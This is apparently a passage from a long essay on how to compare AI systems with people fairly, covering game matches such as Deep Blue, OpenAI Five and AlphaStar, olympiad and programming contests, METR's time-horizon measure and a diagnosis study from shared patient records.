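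The best figures on failure come from OpenAI's 6 October release of results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372. That is about 234 problems, or 6% of those the model tried. The model might solve more with more attempts at each problem.

Comparing that 6% with a human score of zero would be wrong. People score zero on any list of unsolved problems because a problem is removed once someone solves it. The list therefore leaves out centuries of problems that people did solve, many of which the model learned from.

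No one equalised time or resources either. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens. Anthropic's 14 million tokens for the 3-SAT algorithm are about ten million words, which would take someone writing 1,000 words of working a day nearly thirty years to produce. Human specialists had decades to think about these problems, though each spent most of that time on other things.

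So the results are weak evidence of how a typical person would do with equal time and resources. Such a person seems unlikely to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, partly because most people have never learned the mathematics. The same lack of training held back the non-experts who took GPQA with full access to the web. Comparing models with specialists is more informative. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and is one of the most active contributors to Bloom's site, told Quanta Magazine that models are "clearly better at thinking and doing math than I am". He added that his final proofs are simpler and more general than the ones ChatGPT gives him.

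A direct test would need new research questions that neither side had tried. Specialists and a model would get the same papers and proof checker. The organisers would fix the number of weeks and the computing budget in advance, and publish every failure along with the successes.

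## Matches against human players in games

Games come closer to that kind of direct test than research mathematics does, because both sides start from equal positions under the same rules and the winner is clear. But one side may have studied the other beforehand, received more information during play, or acted faster.

### Deep Blue and Watson

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½. An earlier version had lost to him 4–2 the year before. Both sides in chess can see the whole board, so neither had more information about the position. But Deep Blue also had a stored library with an opening book, a database of grandmaster games and tables of endgame positions. In the second game, which it won, its first 17 moves came from the book or the database. Grandmasters also play familiar openings from memory, but under tournament rules they can't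 consult a library at the board.

Kasparov objected to a different inequality, that his games were public and Deep Blue's were not. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, IBM's team made "extensive secret preparations" after Deep Blue lost in 1996, although a smaller version of the machine toured the country playing exhibition games. Kasparov argued that he should have been able to study Deep Blue's earlier games. Canaan and colleagues note that IBM's team had worked hardest on the openings it expected from him, but that none of the preparation aimed specifically at him came up in the match. IBM's knowledge of Kasparov therefore probably made little difference. It may have mattered more that he had to choose openings without knowing how Deep Blue usually played.

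In February 2011 another IBM system, Watson, beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the greatest champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson had no internet connection and worked from about 200 million stored pages. Contestants may buzz in only after the host has finished reading the clue and a light comes on, and anyone who presses early is locked out for a quarter of a second. Jennings and Rutter had to react to the light or anticipate it, while Watson received an electronic signal. It could press the buzzer within about eight milliseconds, so it usually got to answer when all three knew the answer.

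The final winnings ($77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter) therefore exaggerate any difference in knowledge. Each game ends with one clue that everyone answers in writing, without a buzzer. Jennings and Rutter each got both final clues right, while Watson got one wrong, answering Toronto in a category about US cities. Two clues are too few to rank the players, but written answers to every clue would have taken the buzzer out of the comparison.

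### OpenAI Five

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and the game runs in real time. OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, used five copies of one neural network, one for each hero. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that each copy received about 16,000 values describing the game, 7.5 times a second.

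Berner and colleagues tried to give the network only information that a person could also get. But a person sees one part of the map at a time and has to click to check many details, such as an opponent's items, while the network received everything at once. All five copies of the network also received nearly identical data, whereas five people each see their own screen and have to tell each other what they notice. An article in Motherboard, quoted by Canaan and colleagues, compared the system to a team with "programmable mice and telepathy". Berner and colleagues didn't believe that these differences significantly biased the comparison with people. This was a judgement, and an experiment that made the network spend actions on looking around would have been better evidence.

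Reaction time was easier to adjust. In June 2018, OpenAI (2018) gave the system's average as 80 milliseconds, faster than any person. The company soon raised it to 200 and saw no sign that this changed how the system played. It credited the system's strength to teamwork rather than reflexes. The final version averaged 217 milliseconds. People average about 250 in laboratory tests and are probably slower in the middle of a game. The AI researcher Mike Cook saw that the system, even with the longer delay, interrupted spells and combined attacks in ways that seemed impossible for people. Irpan (2019) thought the system's precise, well-timed control in the match against the world champions looked like that of a very skilled person rather than superhuman.

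A defeat in August 2018 gives better evidence about the role of reflexes. OpenAI Five had won two games against a team in the top 0.05% of players. For the third game, the audience deliberately picked a bad combination of heroes for it. OpenAI (2018) reports that the network estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before the game began, and it lost. It had the same data and reaction time in all three games, so those advantages weren't enough to win with a poor line-up. In the first two games it had chosen its own heroes, using a search based on its estimates for 11 million possible match-ups. No human team could make that many comparisons, but choosing heroes well is a legitimate part of Dota.

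In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0. The match used a restricted version of the game with 17 of the 117 heroes, and hand-written rules decided what the system bought. OpenAI then let the public play against the system for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, sometimes before play started, but excluding those lowers the figure only to 99.0%.

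The system's 42 losses came against 29 teams, one of which won ten games in a row. If people had a 0.6% chance of winning every game, such a streak would almost never happen, so that team had presumably found a weakness it could exploit repeatedly. GamesBeat reports that the system played 10.7 years' worth of game time against people in those four days, about as much as it generated in 12 minutes of training against itself. It had vastly more practice than any person, but hardly any of it was against people trying to find its weaknesses. The 99.4% win rate therefore doesn't measure how well it would do against a determined opponent who could play it many times.

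### AlphaStar's first matches

StarCraft II is a war game for two players, each of whom runs an economy, builds an army and directs dozens of units at once. DeepMind's system, AlphaStar, first learned to imitate human games and then trained against many versions of itself. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. TLO wasn't playing his usual race, one of the three sides a player can choose. The agents that beat MaNa had each played the equivalent of up to 200 years of StarCraft.

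AlphaStar didn't look at a screen. It received a list of units with their positions and health, and sent commands directly to the game. People see only part of the map in detail and have to move the "camera" to see the rest. In these ten games, AlphaStar had all the visible parts of the map available at once. (Areas far from a player's own units are hidden from both sides.)

DeepMind said that AlphaStar acted at a speed similar to a person's. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, checked this for the research group AI Impacts using recordings of the games. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute and MaNa 270. In their busiest five seconds, AlphaStar acted at a rate of 495 actions per minute and MaNa at 615.

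MaNa and AlphaStar reached their peak actions per minute in very different ways. MaNa peaked early in the game, when he switched rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. Such actions may help a player warm up, but they hardly affect the game. AlphaStar peaked in battle, where it directed units separately, picked off weak enemy units and kept its own army out of danger. Korzekwa played two games himself to see how much empty clicking can inflate the count. He averaged 50 actions per minute in one and 130 in the other, which he filled with pointless clicks, and thought he played about equally well in both.

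Korzekwa then looked at 15 games between professionals. The players' five-second peaks in combat were usually between 200 and 350 actions per minute, and he couldn't confidently identify any above 450 that consisted only of useful combat commands. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more in each of its wins over MaNa, with perfect accuracy. He concluded that AlphaStar's speed had substantially influenced the result and was probably the main reason it won.

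He acknowledges that he isn't an expert player, that he judged by eye whether a player was mainly fighting, and that his software sometimes misplaced actions by a few seconds. The figures also don't show whether AlphaStar could have won while acting more slowly. Still, the gap between 350 and 500 is large, and measurement errors would have to be heavily biased in one direction to account for it.

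Speed alone can't explain AlphaStar's wins either. Earlier StarCraft programs could perform tens of thousands of actions per minute or view the whole map at once, yet none had beaten even strong amateurs. AlphaStar also had to make good decisions, although the matches couldn't show how good they were.

In January 2019 MaNa beat a version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera, using repeated small raids that it handled badly. This version also had less training than the agents that had beaten him in December. It had trained for about as long as the agents that beat TLO, which lost 94% of their games against those that had beaten MaNa. Because DeepMind changed both the input and the amount of training, the effects of the two changes can't be separated from a single defeat.

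### A camera and a speed limit

DeepMind then revised the conditions with advice from professional players. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes the version that played in 2019. It had to move a camera to see units in full detail. It reacted after a delay of about 110 milliseconds and had to decide in advance when to observe the game next, on average 370 milliseconds later. It could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds.

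That cap works out to 264 of AlphaStar's actions per minute, or up to 792 on the game's own counter. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), one of its actions could include choosing units, giving an order and picking a target, which the game may count as three. However, moving the camera used up AlphaStar's allowance, while the game doesn't count camera movements. In its online games, AlphaStar averaged between 200 and 259 actions per minute, depending on race, compared with 234 to 317 for its opponents. Its peaks were also lower. These totals don't separate combat from empty clicking, a weakness Korzekwa also found in the earlier ones. He looked at some recordings that players believed were of the new version and found peaks of at most 380, none of them in combat.

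AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's European server and was rated above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players, which would leave roughly 180 people ahead of it. Its ratings with the three races were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, compared with about 6,336 for TLO. So the slower version was still an excellent player, but it no longer clearly outclassed professionals.

AlphaStar's opponents didn't know whom they were playing and had little chance to practise against it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings don't directly measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar over repeated games, as one team did with OpenAI Five. Players who studied recordings found that it sometimes made mistakes skilled people almost never make, such as trapping its own units with buildings or continuing a plan that had stopped working. Its rating probably reflects better control than its opponents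 had and worse judgement in some situations.

AlphaStar also still received a list of up to 512 units instead of the picture a human player sees. The list included units hidden behind others and details that people have to remember or work out, such as how soon a unit could attack again. For enemy units outside the camera's view, it gave only the owner, type and position. TLO approved the arrangement as "very fair", but he had joined the project and is a co-author of the paper.

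### Testing the limits one at a time

DeepMind also ran ablations, experiments that change one part of a system and measure the effect. To test the action limit, it trained separate agents under different limits and rated them by their play against a fixed set of other programs.

| Action limit, compared with AlphaStar's usual one | Rating |
|---|---|
| No limit | 1,392 |
| Double | about 1,415 |
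| Usual | 1,540 |
| Half | 1,536 |
| A quarter | about 1,415 |
| A tenth | 1,145 |
| No actions allowed | 0 |

Halving the limit on actions made almost no difference. Removing it lowered the agent's rating by 148 points, which means the agent with the usual limit would win about 60% of games against the one without. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that agents with more actions may have spent their training perfecting small-scale fighting instead of learning varied strategies. The training runs were also short and used only one map and one race, so an agent without a limit might have caught up with more training.

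The camera test used agents that had only learned to imitate people. Against the strongest ordinary opponent built into StarCraft, they won 96% of games when they could see everything without a camera and 87% when they had to use one. The wider view was therefore an advantage, at least for these agents.

The first result in the table shows that AlphaStar's method could produce an agent that did just as well against other programs with half the usual allowance. It doesn't prove that speed didn't matter against MaNa, because the ablations didn't measure play against people. A program may lose to strategies that a professional would recognise at once, and may easily handle a kind of pressure that would make a professional collapse. The natural next step would have been to let the agent with the halved allowance play people online.

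The paper also gives a rough idea of how much AlphaStar relied on human play. Before it played against itself, it learned from 971,000 recordings of games by good players. A new player can also watch professionals, but not that many games. Imitation alone put AlphaStar above 84% of ranked human players. Later training improved it much further, but still rewarded it for following strategies sampled from human games.

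### Is speed part of the skill?

Some people thought the complaints about AlphaStar's speed were misplaced. Canaan and colleagues cite Huang, who argued that it was good for the system to find a strategy that made the most of its advantages, because the research was meant to help with real problems. People also admire professional players such as MaNa partly for their speed, which takes years of practice, and would not ask them to slow down to the speed of an amateur.

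Korzekwa wanted to know whether a computer could make better decisions than people, since everyone already knew it could act faster. Vinyals and colleagues also justify limits on the grounds that StarCraft's designers balanced the game around what human hands can do. A unit that is only moderately useful to a person can become overwhelming when a program controls 30 of them separately. *When Are We Done with Games?* (2019) judged fairness only by movement and perception, leaving out the other dimensions that Canaan and colleagues list. It came out before AlphaStar's final results and concluded that AI hadn't yet mastered Dota 2 or StarCraft II, because programs had beaten top professionals only in restricted versions and limited competitions.

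I would ask about speed and judgement separately, but the two abilities are not independent, because speed also changes which decisions are good. An army whose units need constant individual control is an excellent choice for a fast player but a bad one for a slow player. If researchers slowed down a finished system without retraining it, it would keep choosing armies it could no longer control, and they would underestimate its judgement. The system therefore has to train under the speed limit, as AlphaStar's agents did in the ablations.

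A test of decision-making could also use a deliberately low limit on action speed. The lowest peak rate in combat that Korzekwa found for a winning professional was 215 actions per minute. If a system beat professionals without exceeding that rate in combat, faster clicking couldn't explain the result, although perfect aim might. If it lost, the cause could be poor decisions or an overly strict limit.

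### Language models play Pokémon and chess

Language models revived the dispute in a different form, because they usually need a harness to play a video game. In 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, a role-playing game from the 1990s, using a harness called Gemini Plays Pokémon. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the harness, which read some information directly from the game's memory and combined it with a picture of the screen. The harness also stored a map of the places the model had explored, and the model periodically summarised its earlier moves. The instructions included a few general tips. For one dungeon, a special tool prompted Gemini to solve boulder-pushing puzzles by reasoning through the moves.

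A child with a Game Boy sees the screen and has to remember the map. The boulder tool didn't contain the solutions, but someone had noticed that these puzzles needed separate treatment, which is part of solving them. However, the harness doesn't explain all of the progress, because different Gemini models got very different distances with the same one.

Recall is also hard to rule out. Fans have been publishing complete guides to Pokémon for decades, so a model may be recalling where to go next rather than working it out. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this problem by using new games. A Pokémon game with the same rules but a new map and story would avoid it too, and researchers could also give that version to people who know the original.

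*Orak* (2025), a benchmark of several video games, tested whether seeing the screen made a difference when a model also had a written description of the game. On *Pokémon Red*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3 both with text alone and with text and pictures. GPT-4o scored 38.9 with text alone and 41.7 with both, a difference well within the variation between its runs. The text evidently supplied most of what these models could use. The scores therefore reflect planning more than sight, but a person playing from the screen would need both.

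Chess needs much less translation. In 2025, Google DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle launched Game Arena, where language models play one another. According to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*, the models received the game as text and had to keep track of the pieces themselves, without a chess program or other tools and with nothing to check whether their moves were legal. OpenAI's o3 won the first exhibition tournament.

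Kelly (2026) reports in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess ratings by February 2026. Kelly says the models rely on pattern recognition and something like intuition, as people do, and cites their written reasoning about ideas such as king safety. But chess books and commentaries are full of those ideas, so mentioning them doesn't show how a model chose its move. Games from a starting position with swapped pieces, like the one Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4, would be better evidence of how a model chooses its moves.

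The Arena has since added poker and Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify the liars among them through conversation. Here too, models play only each other. Their ratings show which model plays best under the same conditions, but they can't be placed on a human scale without games against people. Such matches would also need a rule about thinking time. *Pokémon Blue* waits for the next button press, so a model can write pages of reasoning before taking a step. In *StarCraft*, which runs in real time, the model's army would stand still while it reasoned.

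## Time limits, repeated attempts and tools

The simplest time limit, the same number of hours for humans and models, does not equalize effort. In a four-and-a-half-hour exam, a model that produces 50 tokens a second can write about 800,000 tokens, or some 600,000 words of working. A student who writes 20 words a minute without a break manages 5,400. The developer can also run a hundred copies of the model at once, producing a hundred times as much text in the same four and a half hours.

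Word counts exaggerate the difference because people do most of their thinking without writing it down, and nobody knows how to convert that thinking into an equivalent number of words. Still, a faster solver in an exam can try more ideas, check more steps and start again more often, whereas speed in StarCraft mostly helped AlphaStar carry out its decisions.

### Many attempts, one answer

A solver with a 30% chance of success on each of five independent attempts has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, according to the pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

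Producing a correct answer in one of several attempts only helps if someone or something can pick it out. If each attempt has a 30% chance of being right, a solver that makes five attempts and chooses one of the answers at random is still right 30% of the time. Choosing the most common answer works well when the wrong answers are all different, but on a yes-or-no question with the same 30% chance, the majority of five is right only 16% of the time. An imperfect checker helps up to a point. If it accepts every correct answer but also a fifth of the wrong ones, and the solver submits the first answer it accepts, the success rate can't exceed 68%, however many attempts the solver makes.

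*Learning to Reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports how a version of OpenAI's o1 model performed on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary-school students that allows 50 submissions per problem. The model wrote many candidate programs for each problem. Submitting 50 of them at random would have earned 156 points on average. Submitting 50 chosen by OpenAI's selection method earned 213, around the middle of the human field. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection method, the model scored 362, enough for a gold medal. The model was the same each time, but in the last case the contest's tests identified the correct programs.

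Data from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, show that a model's repeated attempts at a task are far from independent. METR usually runs each model about eight times on each of its software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in 83% of cases a model's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent and a task's difficulty depended only on its length, the figure would be about 60%. The formula for independent attempts therefore can't simply be applied to a model's average success rate over a whole test. Five attempts raise a model's score to 83% if it has a 30% chance on every task, but leave it at 30% if it always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the other seven.

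### The 2025 mathematics olympiad

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Both models solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, the threshold for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) collects the companies' statements and a post in which Terence Tao describes the rules for contestants.

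| | Contestants | OpenAI's model | Google's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Two sessions of 4½ hours, three problems in each | Same | Same limit |
| Tools | Pen and paper | No tools or internet | No tools or internet |
| Help | Clarification of the wording | None mentioned | Solutions to earlier problems, general hints and tips |
| Attempts | One student, working alone | Number not published | Several solutions explored in parallel, number not published |
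| Graders | IMO coordinators | Three former medallists, who had to agree | IMO coordinators |

The time limits and tools look well matched between humans and AI, but the help and the number of attempts do not. Contestants spend years practicing on old problems, but they can't bring the solutions into the exam.

Google's grade had more official backing than OpenAI's because the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed it. But *IMO 2025* (2025) objects to the phrase "officially graded", because consulting individual coordinators is not the same as the contest's full marking process. The grades are probably the least doubtful part of either result. OpenAI published its proofs, so any mathematician can check them, but nobody outside the company can check how many it discarded. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, Dolinar said the IMO couldn't validate the methods,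 the amount of computing used or whether people had been involved.

Tao argued that changing the format of an exam changes what its results mean. He asked readers to imagine the leader of a six-student team who gives the students several days per problem, rewrites the questions in a more convenient form, or lets them use textbooks and computer algebra. The leader might let all six work on the same problem together and steer them away from dead ends, or might submit only the best of their individual solutions. If none was good enough, the team could withdraw without anyone hearing about the failure. The students would still have written every solution, but a team that might not reliably reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably win gold under some of these changes. Tao therefore declined to comment on results from any company that had not disclosed its method before the contest.

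*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts these objections but doubts that they matter much. Nearly all high-school students would still score zero with almost all of Tao's changes in place, so a model that solves five problems must be very good at mathematics. That is a good answer to someone who doubts that the models can do olympiad mathematics at all, but it doesn't help much in comparing them with medallists, because the changes would affect medallists' results most.

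The number of attempts matters less if a model can reliably recognise its own failures, because it can then make many attempts and discard the bad ones without outside help. Alexander Wei of OpenAI said that on the sixth problem the model "knew" it didn't have a correct solution, but one problem is not enough to establish that it can do this reliably.

The exam also measured ability poorly that year. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that an olympiad usually has two hard problems, but this one had only one, and it was among the hardest since 2000. Solving every problem except that one is consistent with a wide range of ability. A fixed number of attempts would have made the comparison fairer but would not have narrowed this range.

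### Fifty submissions against one

People sometimes get more attempts than the AI. Alarifi and Alam (2026), in *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, gave GPT-5.5 three IOI tasks and compared its scores with the official human results. They set out the differences in conditions:

| | IOI contestants | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Five hours, shared across three tasks | One response |
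| Submissions per task | Up to 50 | One |
| Feedback | Results on each subtask after every submission | None |
| Score for the task | Best result on each subtask, added up | Result of the one submission |

The scoring rule gives contestants a further advantage beyond their larger number of submissions. A contestant can solve the first subtask with one program and the second with another and get credit for both, whereas GPT-5.5 needed a single program that solved every subtask.

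The average contestant scored 37 or 38 out of 100 on each task. GPT-5.5, averaged over 81 runs per task, scored 67 on the 2022 task, about 31 on the 2024 task and 25 on the 2025 task. Gold medallists scored higher on all three. Alarifi and Alam present this comparison as background rather than a contest, and they ran the model at medium reasoning effort to save time. They note that all three tasks were published before the model's training cut-off, and that the oldest had been online longest. Recall could explain why the model did best on the 2022 task, but with only three tasks, ordinary differences between them could also explain it.

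The results therefore don't establish that contestants are better programmers than GPT-5.5 on the two newer tasks. Alarifi and Alam suggest letting the model see its results and resubmit. An easier first step would be to take random groups of 50 runs from the solutions they have already published and count the model's best result on each subtask, as the IOI does for people. This would show how much of the gap comes from the scoring rule, although the model would still lack feedback.

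### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people need to complete it, and doesn't limit how long anyone works. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a script. One of the longest, making a program for testing financial trades run much faster, takes eight hours.

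The researchers first timed people with about five years' experience in programming, machine learning or computer security. For each task, they took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than the ordinary average does. For attempts of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. They then ran each model about eight times per task and recorded whether each run succeeded.

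For each model, they fitted a curve to its success rate against the length of the task. The formula can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the time people need, and *h* and *β* are chosen to fit the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/(1 + 1), or one half, so *h* is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. This is its 50% time horizon. The number *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. With a *β* of 0.86, which is fairly typical, such a model would succeed on 80% of 22-minute tasks and 20% of nine-hour ones.

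METR (2026) explains that a horizon of 110 minutes means the model has a 50% chance of replacing 110 minutes of human labour, not that it works for that long, and that models usually finish much faster than people. The method therefore avoids having to equate human and machine effort, but it doesn't show whether people or models would do better with equal time or money.

Measuring a task by how long it takes people also doesn't show why it takes that long. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up a network connection. A model with this knowledge in its weights doesn't need that time. A task that takes an hour because people have to look things up is assigned the same length as one that takes an hour of hard thought, so some of a model's time horizon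 may come from recall.

### Knowing the codebase

The measure also depends on how well the people being timed already know the project. Kwa and colleagues had two groups fix several real problems in METR's own code. The code's maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than skilled contractors who had never seen it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's version still needed changes before anyone could use it.

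The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. But contractors often didn't know the tools and had to find out what a program was for, whereas models knew the tools and had trouble with the wider context of the project. The simplest task for the maintainers, adding comments to ten files, took them less than five minutes. A contractor needed 93 minutes, and the models failed in all 30 runs.

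The same model could have a time horizon of an hour when measured against contractors and a few minutes when measured against maintainers. Both figures are valid, but a company should use the contractor figure if it wants to replace a newcomer and the maintainer figure if it wants to replace the person who wrote the code. The maintainers' familiarity with the code is a privileged input, even though they acquired it by doing their jobs.

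### Up to 27 hours

In the original study, the horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew roughly threefold a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

If the contractors' disadvantage were the same on tasks this long, 27 hours would correspond to between 1.5 and 5.5 hours for someone who knew the code. The true figure is probably closer to 27, because people learn their way around a project only once, which takes a smaller share of the time on a long task.

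METR's time horizons for individual models are imprecise. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, so a hard task looks shorter than it is if only the fastest people finish it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any single horizon.

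Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the contractors in the same way as for models. It came to about an hour and a half, although METR paid for up to eight hours of work per task. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is far too low, because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on. A model with a two-hour horizon is therefore not necessarily more capable than the contractors.

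Equal steps on METR's chart aren't equally difficult for models either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Horizons also differ widely between kinds of work. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter when a model had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because of poor perception. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November tests included tasks that depend on judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Repeated attempts help much less on such tasks because no automatic check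 can pick out a good answer.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the companies measured tasks by how long they take staff who know the projects, familiarity alone could explain much of the difference. Real work is also messier than a test with automatic scoring.

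### Scores at different budgets

An earlier METR study, *RE-Bench* (Wijk and colleagues, 2024), gave people and AI equal time on seven machine-learning research tasks, such as making code run as fast as possible. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. A program scored every solution, so an AI agent could divide its hours into several short attempts and keep the highest-scoring one.

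With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, but they gained less from extra time. Reporting only one of these time limits could have made either group look far better than the other.

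The human scores also reflected repeated attempts. Nobody worked for 32 hours, so the 32-hour score came from the best of several eight-hour attempts, mostly by different people. The team leader in Tao's example similarly submits only the best solution. Kwa and colleagues add that the experts had access to AI tools, which may have raised their scores.

The ranking at long time budgets is out of date. Kinniment and colleagues report that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. But the method is still useful, because a curve of score against time shows where each side starts, how much it gains from more time, and whether the lead changes, which a single score can't show. A high start followed by a flat line suggests that the solver quickly uses what it knows and then gets stuck, while a low start followed by a steady rise may mean that the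 solver spent the first two hours learning the problem. An expert who already knew the code would start higher, so giving some participants a day to study it beforehand would show how much of an AI's early lead comes from having more information.

Plotting the same scores against cost can change the result. Suppose an agent costs a tenth as much per hour as an engineer. For the price of eight hours of the engineer's time, a company could run one agent for 80 hours or ten agents for eight hours each. Whether the agent then outscores the engineer depends on how much its score rises after the first eight hours or, with ten agents, on whether the company can tell which solution is best.

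## Diagnosis from the same written record

Time and computing power are hard to equalise between people and models, but researchers can easily give both the same patient's written record. Doctors often work from colleagues' notes, so using a real record is also closer to their work than using an invented case. The most discussed study of this kind began as a preprint by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. The final version appeared in *Science* in April 2026 with "Superhuman" removed from the title. It describes six experiments with OpenAI's o1 models, but only one experiment tested doctors and a model side by side on the same patients.

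### Seventy-six emergency patients

For that experiment, the team randomly chose 80 patients who came to a Boston hospital's emergency room during a two-week period and were then admitted. The preprint analyses 79 of them and the final paper 76. The team copied text from three points in each patient's record. The first was triage, where a nurse decides how urgently someone needs a doctor. This text gave the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, along with the nurse's note. The second text came from the emergency doctor's visit and included laboratory results and written reports of scans. The third came from the notes doctors wrote on admission.

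o1 and two specialists in internal medicine received the same texts and listed up to five possible diagnoses each time. Two other doctors read the whole record, including follow-up visits, to settle the final diagnosis. They then scored each list from 0 to 5. A list succeeded if it scored 4 or 5, meaning that it contained the right diagnosis or something very close.

In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Allen Li, a critic of the study, compares the final paper's results at triage and admission. The patient counts below follow from the percentages.

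| | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (51 of 76) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62 of 76) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

The graders weren't told who had written each list. Software had reduced every answer to a plain ranking, and a language model had spelled out the abbreviations. When the team asked the graders to guess the source, they chose "can't tell" for about 84% of the lists. One grader guessed correctly on 14.8% of them and the other on 2.7%. If those are shares of all the lists, the first grader was right about nine times in ten when willing to guess, so the blinding wasn't perfect. But bias could have produced a 12-point lead only by changing the result on a large share of the lists this grader recognised, and the two graders settled disagreements by discussion.

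Chance is a bigger concern. If the answers were independent, o1's 12-point lead over the first physician at triage would have a standard error of nearly 8 points and a 95% range of about −4 to 27 points. The range for its lead over the second physician would be about 2 to 33 points. But o1 and the physicians diagnosed the same patients, so a calculation based on the cases where o1 and a physician disagreed would probably give somewhat narrower ranges.

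More patients would reduce this uncertainty, but the study would still have only two physicians. At admission, the first physician beat the second by seven patients, while o1 beat the first by two. A third physician might well have matched o1. Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, points out in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (2026) that neither physician was an emergency doctor. Several headlines had nonetheless claimed that AI beat emergency doctors.

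### What the record left out

Because o1 and the physicians read the same text, o1's lead can't come from extra facts about the patients. But they did not have the same stored medical knowledge. If o1 listed a rare disease that a physician had forgotten, the difference could be in recall rather than reasoning. The team could have tested this by asking the physicians afterwards whether they knew the signs of each disease they had missed.

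The written record also left out much of what doctors normally use. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that the study's authors emphasised this limitation. Arjun Manrai, one of the senior authors, said in Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* that doctors also have to listen to the patient and review X-rays and heart tracings. Neither the doctors nor the model could question the patient, which interactive tests of diagnosis allow. A doctor who is used to seeing patients loses more from these restrictions than a model that works from text.

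However, the record contained the results of other people's skilled work. For example, a nurse who writes that a patient looks grey and sweaty has already picked out a fact that matters. Panthagani notes that o1 didn't interview patients, examine them, or decide which tests to order.

She also objects to the scoring. An emergency doctor's first job is to find out whether a patient has something that could kill them. If a patient has chest pain and the list has room for only five diagnoses, the doctor will include a heart attack even when heartburn is more likely. That list can be good medicine and still miss the final diagnosis. This objection applies less to the two internists, because the team asked them for a diagnosis rather than a decision about urgency, but it limits what the result shows about emergency care.

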